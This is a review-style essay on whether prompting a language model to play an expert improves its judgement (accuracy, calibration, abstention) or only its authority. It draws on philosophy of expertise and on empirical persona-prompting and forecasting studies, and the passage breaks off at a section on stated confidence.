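# Does having a language model emulate an expert improve its judgement or only its authority?

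## What judgement and authority are, and three ways a model can emulate an expert

A large language model is a program that continues or answers text, and people often begin by giving it a role, such as a physician, a leading economist or a named person whose opinion they want. Prompt-writing guides often recommend this, according to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), and companies have put real people's names on AI advice. A role might improve the answers, or it might make readers believe them more without improving them. A reader who sees only the answer will struggle to tell which has happened.

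Suppose someone asks a model whether a 58-year-old man should see a doctor this week if his chest tightens on the stairs and eases when he rests. They then ask again in a new conversation that begins with "You are a leading cardiologist". The model's judgement could change, which includes what it recommends, how confident it is, and whether it is willing to answer at all. Its authority could also change, because the reader may trust the second reply more even if it recommends the same thing. A change in wording can involve either. "Exertional angina" can carry information that "tightness on the stairs" lacks, but it can also just sound like something a doctor would say.

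Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two replies to the same question can differ even when no role is involved, and comparing one reply with a role to one without proves very little. A fair test asks the same model many questions, each with and without the role, and uses the answers without the role as a baseline.

### Judgement

Judgement is how well a system decides. Its three measurable parts are accuracy, calibration and knowing when not to answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.

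Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it put 75% confidence on every answer, the gap is 75 − 70 = 5 percentage points. If it put 95% on every answer, the gap is 25 points, though the answers are no worse.

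Real confidences vary from answer to answer, and the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten equal bands, finds the gap in each group and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose the model gives 60 of its answers 95% confidence and gets 48 of them right (80%), then gives the other 40 answers 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. A lower error means better calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used this as its main measure and credited it to 2015 work by Naeini and colleagues.

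The Brier score works answer by answer instead. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0; the score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. For the model that always says 75%:

(70 × (0.75 − 1)² + 30 × (0.75 − 0)²) / 100 = (4.375 + 16.875) / 100 = 0.2125

For the model that always says 95%:

(70 × (0.95 − 1)² + 30 × (0.95 − 0)²) / 100 = (0.175 + 27.075) / 100 = 0.2725

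Lower is better here too. A model that put 50% on every answer, as if it had no idea which were right, would score 0.25. With 70 right answers out of 100, a model that was nearly certain of every answer would score worse than that. If the model uses one confidence level c throughout, its score is 0.21 + (c − 0.7)², which is lowest when c is 0.7, the true rate. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the score worse. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score because it rewards truthful probabilities.

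ECE and the Brier score can disagree. A model that always says 70%, and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the reader decide which answers to doubt, a weakness that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A second model might give 90% confidence on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% on another 40, of which 16 are right. It is also right 70% of the time with an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is better, at 0.15 against 0.21, because its confidence separates good answers from bad ones. So a role that lowered ECE would not necessarily make the model's confidence more useful.

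Knowing when not to answer is a further skill, since a model can estimate its confidence well and then fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) separates the confidence estimate from the policy that turns it into a decision. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and not answering scores zero, then answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence, because the expected score at 80% is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A well-calibrated model that answers at 60% is still deciding badly. Abstention means declining for lack of knowledge, while refusal means declining because the request seems harmful or not permitted. A model can be good at one and poor at the other.

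### Authority

Philosophers who write about expertise mostly have people in mind, but their distinctions also apply to language models. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to trust. An expert in what he calls the objective sense has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, whether or not they are one. Goldman finds the same worry in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one.

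Zagzebski (2012), in *Epistemic Authority*, models her account of authority over belief on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. According to Baril's review of the book, an authority "stands in for" the believer in the search for truth. The authority's belief replaces the believer's own reasons on the question rather than adding to them, which Zagzebski calls preemption. The deference also does not depend on what the authority says, so if the cardiologist had said the opposite, the patient would have had reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in this sense, so her definition does not exclude a language model. Deference is justified, roughly, when a person conscientiously judges that she will do better by believing the authority than by working the matter out herself.

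In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts preemption but thinks this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose Al knows that he will probably get a question wrong, and that Sue, a sophomore, is only slightly less likely to. Sue meets the standard, but Al still shouldn't believe something because she does. Keren holds that an authority passes on good reasons it already has, and that if it has none, its word gives the listener only a misleading reason.

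Keren also points out that a believer, unlike someone forced to buy or sell, can suspend judgement. In an invented example, an expert answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson 60%, with independent errors. A layperson who always follows the expert will form false beliefs on 20% of questions. One who follows the expert only when the two agree, and otherwise suspends judgement, will form false beliefs on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of questions but have no view on 44%. Complete deference is not always the best policy even towards a real expert, and it becomes a worse policy as the expert becomes less reliable.

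For experiments, authority can be defined more simply as the weight people give to an answer because of who or what seems to be giving it. Reliance is how far people act on or agree with a system's answers, whether or not those answers are right. Whether a source deserves its authority depends on its judgement. A model can have more or less authority than it deserves, and a rise in reliance alone does not show which.

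Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between experts, and it's worth running a role-played cardiologist through them.

- **Arguments.** The novice usually cannot check an expert's premises, and has to go partly by how well the expert argues. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can look better informed than they are because of stylistic polish. A model can supply plenty of polish.
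- **Agreement among experts.** Extra voices count only if they are somewhat independent. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. One model answering in turn as a cardiologist, a surgeon and a nurse looks uncomfortably similar.
- **Credentials.** A degree reflects other experts' assessment of someone's competence. Nobody assessed anything when the user typed "leading".
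- **Interests and biases.** Here the novice would have to ask about the company behind the model, and the role is no help with that.
- **Track record.** Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best evidence. Most people today cannot say whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can see who was right.

An accuracy test establishes a model's track record under a given set of instructions. Calling the model a cardiologist in the prompt doesn't give it the track record of human cardiologists.

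### How a model takes on a role

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a document, given its opening. The documents include books, news articles, computer code and forum arguments, and their writers differ widely in what they know. Predicting them well requires some grasp of who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a language model can continue only if it has some model of Obama. The same is true of a cardiology textbook and of a frightened post by someone who has just read about heart attacks.

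Developers then instruction-tune the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing replies that follow the request and suit people's preferences, including their preference for accuracy. Marks and colleagues see this as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model can already write. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence, with the Assistant as the default and other roles as departures from it.

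A role usually arrives through the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. It changes the text the model is continuing, and so which replies are likely, but not the numbers inside the model that store what it learned in training. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied the part, because many characters fit the opening lines and the conversation gradually narrows them down. The model may also adopt the role only partly. Lu and colleagues observed that the models they studied (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) would typically act as a lawyer or researcher while still identifying themselves as AI. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) accordingly distinguishes the prompt from the behaviour it elicits.

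A role can stop a model from giving a correct answer that it can otherwise give. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the square root of 27. With no role, it gave the correct simplification, 3√3. With "You are a preschool student" in the system prompt, it replied that it didn't know and proposed playing with blocks. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which a model that can state that the Earth orbits the Sun asserts the opposite when playing Aristotle.

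Those roles hold knowledge back, whereas people who assign an expert role hope it will draw more knowledge out. *PerMix-RLVR* gives the intuition that the role puts the task in context and so activates a more relevant part of what the model knows. For this to work, the default Assistant must be leaving some of its knowledge unused. That is plausible for a model that has only been pretrained, for which a forum guess is as natural a continuation as a specialist's opinion. It is less obvious after instruction tuning, which has already pushed the model towards accurate replies. A role could also bring out an expert's manner without the knowledge, since cardiologists' writing, for example, differs from other people's in vocabulary and confidence as well as in correctness. Tests of accuracy disagree, and *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) calls the earlier findings mixed.

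Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour this account explains, and they expect that much larger amounts of later training could build abilities that don't come from any character in the original text.

### Three forms of emulation

*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) sorts role-playing systems by whether they portray a group, a well-known figure or an individual known through personal data. Emulations of experts fall into much the same three categories, and they differ most in how much new information they give the model.

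An **expert role** tells the model to answer as a kind of expert, such as "You are an emergency physician" or, in the survey's example, "You are a mathematician". The role hints at what sort of answer the user wants but adds no medical or mathematical knowledge. Chen and colleagues write that such roles draw on statistical stereotypes already in the model, so the model answers like a typical emergency physician as depicted in its training text. If the prompt also contains a treatment guideline, the model has new knowledge, and testers would need to give the baseline the same guideline before crediting the role with any improvement.

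A **named-person prompt** gives the name of a real person, perhaps with a short description. How much the name adds depends on what the model has learned about that person. There are centuries of text about Socrates. For a good cardiologist at a regional hospital who has published little, the model may have almost nothing to draw on and will probably emulate a generic cardiologist instead, though the reader still sees the person's name.

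A copy built on a **person-specific record**, such as interviews, survey answers, messages or past decisions, is the only one of these that adds substantial information about how someone thinks. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways of supplying the record. A developer can paste it into the prompt, as one earlier project did with two hours of interview transcripts, have the system search it for passages relevant to each question, or train the model further on it. The instructions for one such copy, in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), tell the model to treat a person's past answers "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy", because the aim is to predict answers to questions the person has not yet faced. No record captures everything, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every such copy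 as lossy by design.

A record also introduces a new standard of success, fidelity, which is how closely a copy reproduces the person's judgements, whether or not they are correct. *Work Agents* (2026) contrasts fidelity with professional competence: two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same records because they start from different assumptions, and a faithful copy of either should reproduce that analyst's conclusion even where the other's is better. The proper test compares the copy's decisions with the person's on cases kept out of the record, with comparable information available to both, so even a perfect score would not show that the decisions were correct.

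## Whether an expert role makes answers more accurate

The case for giving a model an expert role holds only if the model has knowledge it doesn't use by default, naming an expert is the best change of wording for getting it to use that knowledge, and the answers then become more correct rather than just sounding more like an expert's.

Model developers also recommend expert roles in their own guides. Google tells users to "assign a role", Anthropic's documentation includes a template beginning "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI suggests "You are a world-class Python developer", as Basil, Shapiro and colleagues point out in *Playing Pretend* (2025).

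### Early results

People have been asking language models to act as experts for nearly as long as ChatGPT has existed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that told people to start with "Act as a" and fill in the role. Researchers were already automating the practice. In *ExpertPrompting* (Xu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 read each request, described the person best placed to answer it, and then answered as that person. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) uses the same method and reproduces some of the earlier paper's examples, in which the model assigns an environmental scientist to a question about deforestation, an astronomer to one about an eclipse, and a linguist to a grammar exercise about a dog barking at a postman.

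Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, reported that roles helped models, including Llama 2, on several tests of arithmetic and everyday reasoning. Some of the roles were odd, such as playing the coin in a task about keeping track of coin flips. Any effect of that role on the answers can't have come from emulating an expert.

Salewski and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, used GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to compare experts with more neutral characters, such as a student. According to Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the study had no condition without a role. Without that baseline, a gap between the expert and the student could mean either that the expert role helps or that the student role hurts.

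Zheng and colleagues (2024) did include a baseline in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found no reliable benefit. More of the roles reduced accuracy on Llama 3 70B, while hardly any affected the Qwen2.5 models. Trying to pick the best role for each question automatically often worked no better than picking one at random.

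By late 2024, the literature included favorable papers and a large negative one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found 21 papers that used roles to try to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without saying which version, and several papers lacked a baseline. Another paper had a stronger model process the answers given in role, so any improvement could not be credited to the role alone.

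### Roles against a baseline

In August 2025 Luz de Araujo and colleagues published the comparison that many of those papers had left out. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models ranged from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions with known answers, covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics, law, physics, logic puzzles and popular misconceptions, among other subjects. The researchers set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in the models' choice of words.

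They started from what a role ought to do. An expert role should at least not make the answers worse, so they measured its expertise advantage:

advantage = accuracy with the role − accuracy at baseline

An irrelevant detail, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", should make no difference at all. Their robustness measure takes the worst case from a set of such details:

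robustness = the lowest advantage among the irrelevant roles

A perfectly robust model would score zero.

Finally, a role with more relevant knowledge should do better than one with less. To check this, they ranked roles by how well each ought to perform and compared that ranking with the actual one, using a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

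Suppose a model scores 70% as an unrelated expert, 73% as an expert in a neighbouring field and 72% as an expert in the right field. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement with the expected order, and −1 means a complete reversal. Luz de Araujo and colleagues call this measure fidelity, but it doesn't measure how closely the model imitates a real person.

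Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. A role with no effect would also score 100%, so a high score doesn't mean that the role improved accuracy. Improvements were less common. The best results came from Llama-3.1-70B, where a role written for the particular question improved accuracy on 10 of the 27 tasks (37%) and reduced it on none. With Gemma-2-27B, very specialised roles reduced accuracy on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

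More surprisingly, irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour significantly changed performance in 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Part of this comes from the measure, which used the worst result among the twelve names or six colours. The worst of twelve will usually look bad even if names have no effect. If each name had a 2.5% chance of producing a false drop, and the tests were independent and uncorrected, at least one of the twelve would do so in about 26% of tasks (1 − 0.975¹²). For six colours the figure is 14%, the same as the lowest rate in the results. Chance could therefore explain the bottom of the range but not the 59% at the top. A separate analysis of averages, rather than worst cases, also found that names and colours lowered accuracy.

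Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to make models less sensitive to irrelevant attributes by telling them to ignore these, or by having them answer first without a role and revise afterwards. These measures worked for the two models of 70 billion parameters or more and preserved the effect of expert roles, but they made the smaller models worse.

In December 2025, Basil and colleagues tested six commercial models on harder questions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One test was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions. People with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65% on it, and skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access score 34%. The other test used 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten possible answers. The researchers asked every question 25 times under each prompt to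 reduce the effect of lucky answers.

No expert role reliably beat the baseline on GPQA Diamond for any model. On MMLU-Pro the same was true of five of the six models, and nine of the differences were significant and negative. All five expert roles helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 points (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain, so keeping the roles when moving from the older model to the newer one would probably not have improved accuracy.

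The baseline in this experiment was not entirely neutral, since it opened with "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." Basil and colleagues therefore measured what an expert role adds to a prompt that already calls the model very intelligent. Most people's prompts also come after instructions from the model's developer, so this is arguably the comparison that matters in practice.

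### Whether the default leaves knowledge unused

Like Claude Haiku 3.5 playing a preschool student, other models became less accurate when given an ignorant role. Basil and colleagues told models to answer as a layperson, as a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and as a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. All three roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the four-year-old role also lowered GPT-4o's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Accuracy rose by about 0.7 percentage points with each step up in the role's education, from uneducated to graduate level.

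Ignorant roles lowered accuracy much more readily than expert roles raised it. We would expect this if instruction tuning had already brought the default assistant close to the best accuracy a role can achieve. This asymmetry also explains how an expert role can look impressive next to a novice role when it is no better than the plain model.

Still, a model's default performance isn't always its best. Basil and colleagues found that a role could greatly change the results on an individual question, in either direction, even when the average over all questions hardly moved. A model that answers a question correctly in 15 of 25 tries can evidently reach the answer but often doesn't. In the experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the baseline did significantly worse than every irrelevant role on between 3% and 14% of tasks, depending on the model. Being called Larissa or liking yellow supplies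 no knowledge of the subject, so the model could already do better than its default on those tasks.

The young-child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points, the oddest result of this kind. One such result can easily turn up by chance among dozens of comparisons, and Basil and colleagues treat this one as a quirk of the model. If the gain is real, it would suggest that a role doesn't need expertise to raise accuracy.

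So the first premise holds in a weak form. Models miss some questions that they could answer under a different prompt, but these experiments give little reason to think that an expert role would draw out those answers.

### Whether the named expertise matters

If naming an expert brings out that expert's knowledge, a model told it is a physicist should answer physics questions better than one told it is an economist. Basil and colleagues compared expert roles in the question's field, a neighbouring field and an unrelated field. On GPQA Diamond, none of the three beat the baseline significantly. When given the unrelated role, Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer because the question was outside its assigned field.

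Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, as expected, models answered slightly more accurately when the expert's field was closer to the subject of the question. Each step, from an unrelated field to a neighbouring one and from there to the right one, added about 0.2 percentage points on average, or two more correct answers per 1,000 questions. In many tasks, the three kinds of expert performed about equally well across most of the models.

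Specialisation looked more promising, with a gain of 0.8 points for each step towards a narrower expert. A second model, Gemma-2-27B, read each question and wrote three expert roles for it, one broad (such as an expert in history), one focused (ancient history) and one very narrow (Minoan civilization). Across all the models and tasks, the focused and narrow experts produced significant gains, while broad experts and fixed roles like "You are an expert in biology" did not.

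But these tailored roles also give the model guidance on the task. One of the examples used to teach Gemma to write them is a problem about how a pizza's area grows with its diameter, and the narrow role is "an expert in computing the area of a circle", which hints at the solution. Another example is for a task in which the model must answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. The narrow expert there is skilled at using information from the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which repeats the task's instruction. Expert roles either helped or did no harm on this task in all nine models.

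A fair test would give the model the same hint without the expert role ("This problem is about the area of a circle") and see whether the gain remains. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't include that condition. Until someone runs that test, their result is at least as good a reason to tell a model what kind of problem it faces as to tell it that it is an expert. This fits with the advice of Basil and colleagues to work on task-specific instructions and examples instead of roles.

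The effect also varied by subject. In history, expert roles helped or did no harm for every model, while in physics and engineering they harmed or failed to help. It's hard to see why a role would draw out unused knowledge of history but not of physics. Perhaps a role mostly shifts the emphasis of an answer, which can help when choosing between historical interpretations but does little for a calculation.

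### Correct answers and better-looking ones

The two studies above scored answers against a key, so any improvement they found was in correctness. Many other tests of roles use a second AI model as the grader, which makes it hard to tell better answers from ones that only look better. Hu and colleagues (March 2026) used both methods, so their experiment is useful even where their explanation is doubtful.

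The researchers tested six fairly small models. Three were ordinary instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), and one was Mixtral, which activates only parts of its network for each word. The other two were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and had been trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers wrote 12 roles, each in three lengths. Eight were experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and the humanities, and four described behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor. The shortest mathematician prompt was "You are a mathematician." The longest ran to about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and included a statement that the model double-checks every arithmetic operation.

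The measure of accuracy was MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. A model that appears to be Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6% at baseline, 68.0% with the minimal role, and 66.3% with the long role.

MT-Bench tested the quality of written answers with 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored the replies from 1 to 10. Long expert roles raised scores for extracting information from a text (by 0.65), science and engineering (0.60), reasoning (0.40), writing, and role-play. They lowered scores for coding (by 0.65), the humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10).

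Hu and colleagues conclude that roles help with whatever a model learned in instruction tuning, such as tone, format and following the user's intent, but worsen its recall of facts learned in earlier training. They suggest this happens because a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode. This explanation would reconcile the conflicting literature, so it is worth checking carefully.

The grader's scores are the weaker half of the evidence because they combine helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity, so a reply can gain a point without becoming more accurate. In one example from the paper, Qwen wrote an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without a role, it scored 7. With the role of a professional writer, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a list of specific points for the supervisor to consider, and scored 9. The second email may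 well be better, but the task didn't depend on getting facts right. Hu and colleagues explain the gain in science in a similar way. They think the role adds no knowledge but steers the model towards a structured format that suits the grader.

They defend the use of an AI grader by noting that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time in the original work on MT-Bench. That is a reason to think people would also prefer the email with the subject line. It doesn't show that people or graders can spot a wrong answer in a field they don't know, and the worry with an expert role is that it will produce confident, well-organised errors.

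The grader can catch an answer that is plainly wrong. Asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral-7B with no role correctly found that only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3, and answered 35/36. When given the role of a mathematician, it counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" below 3, and its mark dropped from 9 to 1.5. Telling the model that it was careful evidently didn't make it check its arithmetic.

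The category results are also noisy. Each rests on ten questions, and the paper's own figures do not quite agree with each other. Its full table of results for Qwen2.5-7B puts the gain in extraction at 0.20, not 0.65, and the loss in the humanities at 0.85, not 0.20. The averages from that table are steadier:

| Model | MT-Bench: baseline | MT-Bench: average of all 12 roles | MT-Bench: matching expert | MMLU: baseline | MMLU: average of all 12 roles | MMLU: matching expert |
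|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

On MT-Bench, the matching expert scores about the same as the average of all 12 roles, which include the critic, the safety monitor and many experts in the wrong field. This is further evidence against the idea that the named expertise is what improves the answers. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the reasoning models, where every role, matching or not, raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science. They think any extra text at the start strengthens the chain of reasoning in the fields that the models' later training had covered.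 Even in these models the overall effect was small, with R1-Llama gaining about 0.2 points and R1-Qwen losing 0.05.

Mistral-7B's results are a serious problem for the claim that roles help with tone, format and style. If they did, its marks for writing and role-play should have gone up. Instead they fell from 8.05 to 7.45 and from 8.60 to 7.05, and its marks in the other six categories fell too. The grader also gave Mistral by far the highest baseline marks, which is odd because it was the weakest of the three ordinary models on MMLU.

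The categories also appear to have been sorted to fit the results. Scores rose in science and fell in the humanities, though both draw on facts learned in early training. They also rose in reasoning but fell in mathematics, which consists largely of reasoning.

The losses on MMLU are large and consistent, and they don't depend on a grader's judgement. Hu and colleagues didn't have the models write answers. They measured the probability each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the question, and counted the most probable letter as its choice. This avoids penalising a model for untidy formatting, but it also gives the model no chance to reason before answering, and anything in the prompt that tilts the model towards a particular letter will change the score.

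Hu and colleagues had no social science expert role, so they used a "helpful assistant" role instead. With it, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Blind guessing among four options gets about 25%, so a model that had lost all access to its knowledge should still have done slightly better. The role probably made Llama favour certain answer letters whatever the question was. In MMLU's miscellaneous subjects, accuracy with the same role fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. A general switch from recalling facts to following instructions would not explain why the role did so much more harm in the social sciences.

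None of this shows that expert roles make answers more accurate. In a small model that has to answer immediately, a paragraph about its expertise can noticeably lower accuracy, and a longer paragraph can lower it further. But the result is much weaker evidence about a large model that writes out its reasoning. Basil and colleagues, who let the models reply normally, mostly found no difference in accuracy.

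Hu and colleagues also built PRISM, a system that learns when to answer as though it had been given a role and when to use the unmodified model. The model compares its own answers with and without an expert role, and a small added component learns from the cases where the role produced the better answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, this kept the MMLU score at 71.7% and raised the MT-Bench average from 7.56 to 7.76. The system used the role-trained component for only about 6% of MMLU questions, so it answered almost all of these factual questions without the expert role.

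### Economic forecasts

Exam questions are an imperfect test because a model may have seen them, or similar ones, in training, and because most people want an expert for other things. Forecasting is closer to professional judgement, and forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Two groups of economists have used language models to imitate surveys of professional forecasters, and they seem at first to disagree about whether a description of the forecaster helps.

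Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, took their expert descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million invented experts. They searched it for economists who knew about monetary policy and the euro area, then removed near-duplicates, descriptions that named a real person, and experts with an agenda. That left 2,368 descriptions, including one of a political economist interested in currency devaluations and southern Europe's debts.

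They gave each description to GPT-4o and had it fill in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters as that person, for 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025. Every prompt also contained the latest economic data, the median forecasts from the previous round and the bank's most recent policy statement. The model forecast inflation, core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), growth and unemployment. For comparison, they ran the same prompt 100 times per round without a description.

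The descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy. The average gap in error between the two versions was 0.01 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Both versions were about as accurate as the human panel.

The invented economists also agreed with each other much more closely than the human forecasters did. For inflation in the current year, the typical spread of their forecasts (the standard deviation) was 0.03 percentage points, against 0.16 among the human forecasters. For long-term unemployment it was 0.024 against 0.58. In most cases at least half of the 2,368 gave exactly the same number. Their answers are close to a single forecast repeated 2,368 times, so consulting more of them adds very little, as with Goldman's guru and followers. A policymaker who saw all the forecasts on a chart could easily mistake their agreement for overwhelming evidence.

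The shared information probably explains much of this. A model that has read last quarter's median forecast has an obvious number to stay near, and a role with an interest in devaluations gives it little reason to move away from it. Human forecasters see last quarter's median too, but they also have their own models and views of where the economy is going.

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to simulate the American survey from 1999 to 2023. They looked up the real forecasters rather than inventing them, and gave the model each person's name, degree, university, employer, job title and country of origin. They report that removing these details made the forecasts worse. Iadisernia and Camassa describe their own result as partly in contrast to this.

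The contrast mostly disappears in the detailed figures. Without the personal details, errors rose by an average of 14% for the current quarter and 6% for forecasts four quarters ahead. But only five of the 44 comparisons (22 economic variables at two horizons) were statistically significant. Leaving out one variable, real consumer spending, reduces the averages to about 11% and 3%. The fully informed model's current-quarter error on that variable was about 15 times the human panel's, which suggests a technical fault, such as a confusion over units.

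The results are closer still for the variables that both groups studied, or their nearest American equivalents. Four quarters ahead, removing the details raised Hansen and colleagues' errors by 2% for inflation, 7% for core inflation, 4% for real GDP and 2% for unemployment. For the current quarter, the errors on the two measures of inflation fell by 10% and 16%. The unemployment error was 0.91 percentage points, so a 2% increase is about 0.02 points, the same order of magnitude as the difference that Iadisernia and Camassa could not distinguish from zero.

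The two might still differ slightly. GPT-4o mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o and may be more sensitive to the wording of a prompt. A real job at a real bank could also carry information that an invented research interest does not. A name might also lead the model to draw on the person's published work, in which case the benefit would come from naming the person, not from describing their expertise. Hansen and colleagues' design doesn't separate these possibilities.

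Information did matter in Hansen and colleagues' experiment. When they removed the current data and previous forecasts as well as the personal details, the average error was nearly nine times as large for the current quarter and two and a half times as large four quarters ahead. Someone with limited time to write a prompt would therefore improve accuracy far more by including last quarter's forecasts than by including a biography.

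Neither experiment quite compares an expert role with no role. Hansen and colleagues' shortened prompt still begins "You are a participant on a panel of Survey of Professional Forecasters", and Iadisernia and Camassa's baseline seems to keep a similar opening. Both experiments therefore compare a forecaster who has a life story with one who doesn't. The life story adds little or nothing, but telling the model to act as a professional forecaster may have helped both versions.

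### Which models this covers

The evidence against a reliable gain in accuracy comes from tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, and open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generations. Hu and colleagues published in 2026, but they tested older models, all of which except Mixtral had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of these is a leading model of late 2026.

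Lennart Meincke, who worked on the experiments with Basil, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people assumed roles would help a great deal when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". This fits the idea that better training leaves less unused knowledge for a role to bring out. A model that already answers nearly every question in a field correctly also has little room to improve.

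In the experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, however, larger models made better use of roles written for the particular question, and were more likely to do better as an expert in the right field than in the wrong one. A much larger model might therefore benefit more from a well-chosen expert role than the models tested did. But larger models were no less sensitive to irrelevant details in the role, such as a favourite colour, so such details might still make a much larger model's answers worse.

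## What an expert role does to confidence and caution

An expert role can change how confident a model says it is and how readily it warns of danger, even if its accuracy stays the same. A model playing a cardiologist might state 95% confidence in an answer it would otherwise have given 75%, or tell a man with a tight chest to go straight to hospital instead of to his own doctor. Neither change requires more medical skill. Either could make the advice better or worse, depending on how confident and cautious the model already was.

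### Stated confidence

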